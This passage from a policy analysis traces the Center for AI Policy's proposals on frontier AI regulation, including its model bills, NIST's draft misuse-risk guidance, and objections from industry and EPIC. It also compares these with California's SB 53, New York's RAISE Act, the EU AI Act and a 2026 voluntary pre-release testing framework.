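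Later evidence partly supports CAIP's prediction that companies would ignore voluntary standards. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites two scorecards. One grades companies on the voluntary safety commitments that 20 of them signed in Seoul in May 2024. Anthropic received a B–, and the other leading developers received a C or worse. The other scorecard, by the Future of Life Institute, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Both graders are advocacy groups, and a company may run tests that it does not report. The paper also cites Oxford researchers who found that companies' own safety frameworks already matched much of the EU's code of practice. The largest developers have therefore adopted voluntary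 standards on paper, but outsiders cannot easily tell how well they carry them out.

CAIP also doubted that NIST was the right body to oversee AI companies. In April 2024, two Senate proposals, the Future of AI Innovation Act and a framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King, would have given NIST more responsibilities. The Center for AI Policy's *US Senate Gets Ready to Pile More AI Responsibilities on NIST* (2024) called this "counterproductive", on the grounds that NIST was committed to voluntary standards and had no interest in regulating. CAIP wanted a dedicated regulator. The memo's published highlights do not explain why giving NIST extra duties would do harm rather than too little good. One possible reason is that Congress might then consider the job done.

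However, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) did not want NIST to do less. When news outlets reported plans for mass layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute, CAIP called them "an alarming threat" to the country's ability to develop responsible AI.

### The model bills

CAIP drafted two bills for members of Congress to use as templates. The first was the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the bill would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to regulate advanced AI and issue permits. The agency could also have acted on its own in an emergency. Developers who broke the law would have faced civil and criminal liability, and employees who reported violations would have had legal protection.

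The second bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, gave private auditors a central role. As the Center for AI Policy (2025) described it, a developer of one of the largest general-purpose systems would first hire an independent auditor to certify that the system had sufficient safeguards to prevent a catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a permit to deploy the system. The bill also set security standards for AI data centers, including checks on who their customers are, and a standard of care for lawsuits over damage caused by AI. It kept the emergency powers and added compensation for innocent parties.

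Under NIST's guidance, the developer alone judges whether the risk is low enough for release. CAIP's bill would have required two outside parties to agree.

The permit requirement would have applied to far fewer developers, though, since it exempted anyone who spent less than $1 billion on training. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing. Newsom objected that even this limit was too high, since "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". His objection applies with more force to a limit ten times higher. CAIP could reply that a narrow law is easier to pass and spares small companies the cost of an audit, but a developer that spent $900 million on a model good at designing pathogens would have needed no permit.

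CAIP pursued both binding and voluntary rules in March 2025. On March 11, eight days before it posted its second NIST comment, it answered a White House request for ideas for President Trump's AI Action Plan. The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) called third-party national security audits of advanced AI the "number one priority" for the administration's AI policy. The executive summary does not say whether companies could refuse the audits, but CAIP's press release the next day called them mandatory. CAIP also asked the government to collect data on cyber incidents by recognizing frontier AI as essential infrastructure. This resembles its request that NIST include security incidents in incident reports, except that the government would gather the information.

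### Why CAIP worked on voluntary guidance

In *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center for AI Policy described the proposals in its bill as "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity. It conceded that they were ambitious by the standards of Congress, but said that every step toward them was a step in the right direction, and offered to help with compromise bills or small pieces of its own bill.

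The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had already taken this approach. Two days before NIST released the first draft, it offered Congress three shorter proposals in *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection. CAIP said it did so because the election-year calendar was crowded. Its NIST comments fit the same approach, though its remark about steps in the right direction referred to legislation.

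Good guidance would also make a law like CAIP's easier to apply. An auditor who must certify "sufficient safeguards" needs to know what to test and how strict to be, and statutes rarely include that much detail. CAIP seems to have valued NIST for this kind of work. In its article on generative AI, it praised NIST's plan for global AI standards and wrote that standards had to be "reasonably full of operational detail". CAIP's bill also exempted most developers, so voluntary guidance would have remained the only federal advice for them.

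With this strategy, companies may cite good voluntary guidance as proof that no law is needed. CAIP did not address this risk in its summaries.

### Objections from business, and EPIC's position

In their article on the first draft, Abbate and Lekas of SIIA, the software trade group, pointed out that lawmakers increasingly use NIST's recommendations as a starting point for policy. They feared that the practices might "become incorporated into regulation without accounting for the difficulties of implementation", and that overly strict recommendations could hurt innovation, especially among open-source developers. SIIA still supported writing the AI Safety Institute into law and funding it properly, and it told NIST that getting the draft right mattered more than finishing it quickly.

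The mechanism SIIA described is real. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold based on the computation used to train a model, and CSIS reports that most state bills on advanced AI still use it as their reference point, although the order is no longer in force. CSIS does not trace any state provision to NIST AI 800-1. It says recent laws are similar because the same few companies, academics and advocacy groups helped shape them.

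SIIA's concern also applies to CAIP's own bill. If nobody can yet measure misuse risk reliably, an auditor has little basis for certifying that a model is safe, and a mistake matters more when a permit depends on the certification. This is a strong argument for keeping untested methods out of a statute but a weaker one against audits in general, because an auditor could still check whether a company ran the tests it promised and obeyed its own limits.

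The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the largest American business lobby, did not discuss whether the guidance should become law. It asked NIST to explain the document's purpose, since the executive order had called for consensus industry standards and advice on red-teaming, and the Chamber thought the draft provided neither. It had a point about red-teaming, which only one of the draft's practices covers. The Chamber also objected that NIST placed "unrealistic responsibilities" on the original developers and ignored everyone else who handles a model. It wanted NIST to judge AI by its marginal risk and compare it with the people and older systems it would replace. It warned that the guidance could harm open-source AI and asked NIST to confirm that companies need not publish their documentation.

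NIST's second draft partly addressed these objections by putting more emphasis on marginal risk and adding a section on the supply chain. Other groups had asked for similar changes, so the Chamber cannot take sole credit for them.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, came closest to asking for enforcement. Its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) called for "strong incentive structures and accountability mechanisms" so that developers would "faithfully adopt" NIST's practices. But it did not say what these should be, and its formal recommendations did not include enforceable standards. Instead, EPIC asked NIST to cover bias and discrimination in the guidance, give privacy more weight, and explain the benefits and limits of open models and privacy-enhancing technologies. It argued that attackers also exploit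 weaknesses such as bias, for instance by introducing it into a model used in financial services to disrupt markets. EPIC has long supported AI regulation elsewhere, so its restraint here probably reflects the limits of what NIST could do.

### What became of the guidance

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. NIST had released the second draft, which was based partly on that order, five days earlier. NIST still kept the comment period open, and CAIP offered its five changes as ways to "strengthen the final document".

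NIST does not appear to have published a final version of NIST AI 800-1. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still described it as a draft in a March 2026 update. Nobody has formally adopted the guidance, even as voluntary advice, and there has been no later version that could reflect CAIP's remaining requests.

The office that wrote the draft guidance still exists under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CSIS sees the change as part of a wider move away from the word "safety", and notes that Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The American center has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would give the center the legal basis and funding that SIIA had wanted, according to the American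 Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

### What later laws require

While NIST's draft made no progress, other governments passed binding rules. Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet these duties, which apply whether or not a developer signs it. The table, based on CSIS's analysis, compares these rules with CAIP's 2025 requests.

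| CAIP's request | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set unacceptable risk levels before measuring risk | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Clarify what to share beyond public reports | Partly: incident reports go to the authorities | Partly: incident reports go to the authorities | Partly: incident reports and technical documentation |
| No retaliation against staff who raise concerns | Yes | No: legislators removed the protection | Yes, mainly through a separate EU directive |
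| Report security incidents | Partly: reports due in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Partly: reports due in 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Yes: five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Give examples of deployment options | No | No | No |

CSIS finds that most of the laws require developers to disclose which tiers of risk they consider acceptable. It does not mention any rule that they must do so before testing. But developers must also publish their safety frameworks, at least in redacted form, and generally review them every year, which would make it harder for a company to hide that it had raised its limit after a bad result.

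The two state laws apply to few companies. They cover developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million and models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the public estimates that CSIS used, only three models exceeded that level in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. NIST's definition, which starts at tens of billions of parameters, covers many more models.

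CAIP's highest priority, independent audits, has fared worse than most of its requests to NIST. Legislators removed a requirement for outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so developers need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement in its bill, SB 315. The EU code also calls for outside evaluators, but it exempts developers whose model is similar to one already considered safe or who cannot find suitable experts. On misalignment, SB 53 and the RAISE Act go further than NIST did, because both include loss of control among the risks that developers must address.

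Congress could override the state laws. The Trump administration wants a light federal law to replace them, and in December 2025 it set up a task force to challenge them in court. The federal bill closest to CAIP's came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that it would require independent audits and transparency reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the government would license the auditors, who could see a company's unredacted records at any time. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could consider an emergency order.

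### The "voluntary framework" of 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some officials wanted to make it mandatory, but that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, kept it voluntary and limited the testing period to 30 days. The order states that nothing in the section creating the framework authorizes mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order's main flaw was its failure to make the framework mandatory.

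Others soon argued that the framework was mandatory in practice. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, made this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner concluded that the framework was voluntary "in name only", because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had similarly called the system "de facto involuntary".

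The OpenAI case is the better evidence for this view, since OpenAI held back a product and waited for official approval, as it would under a licensing law. But Conner only infers that OpenAI did so because it feared the treatment Anthropic received, and two cases do not show that every developer of a powerful model now needs permission.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced that the advocacy group Protect Democracy was suing for information about it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether developers could share their models with foreign governments.

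CAIP had wanted a different kind of compulsion. Under its 2025 bill, a developer would have known in advance that it needed a permit, and an independent auditor would have examined the model before any official decided. In the system Conner describes, officials can delay a model using standards that outsiders cannot check, which makes it easier to favor one company or punish another. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to grant that power by law, for limited periods, with mandatory disclosure and a right to challenge the decision in court.
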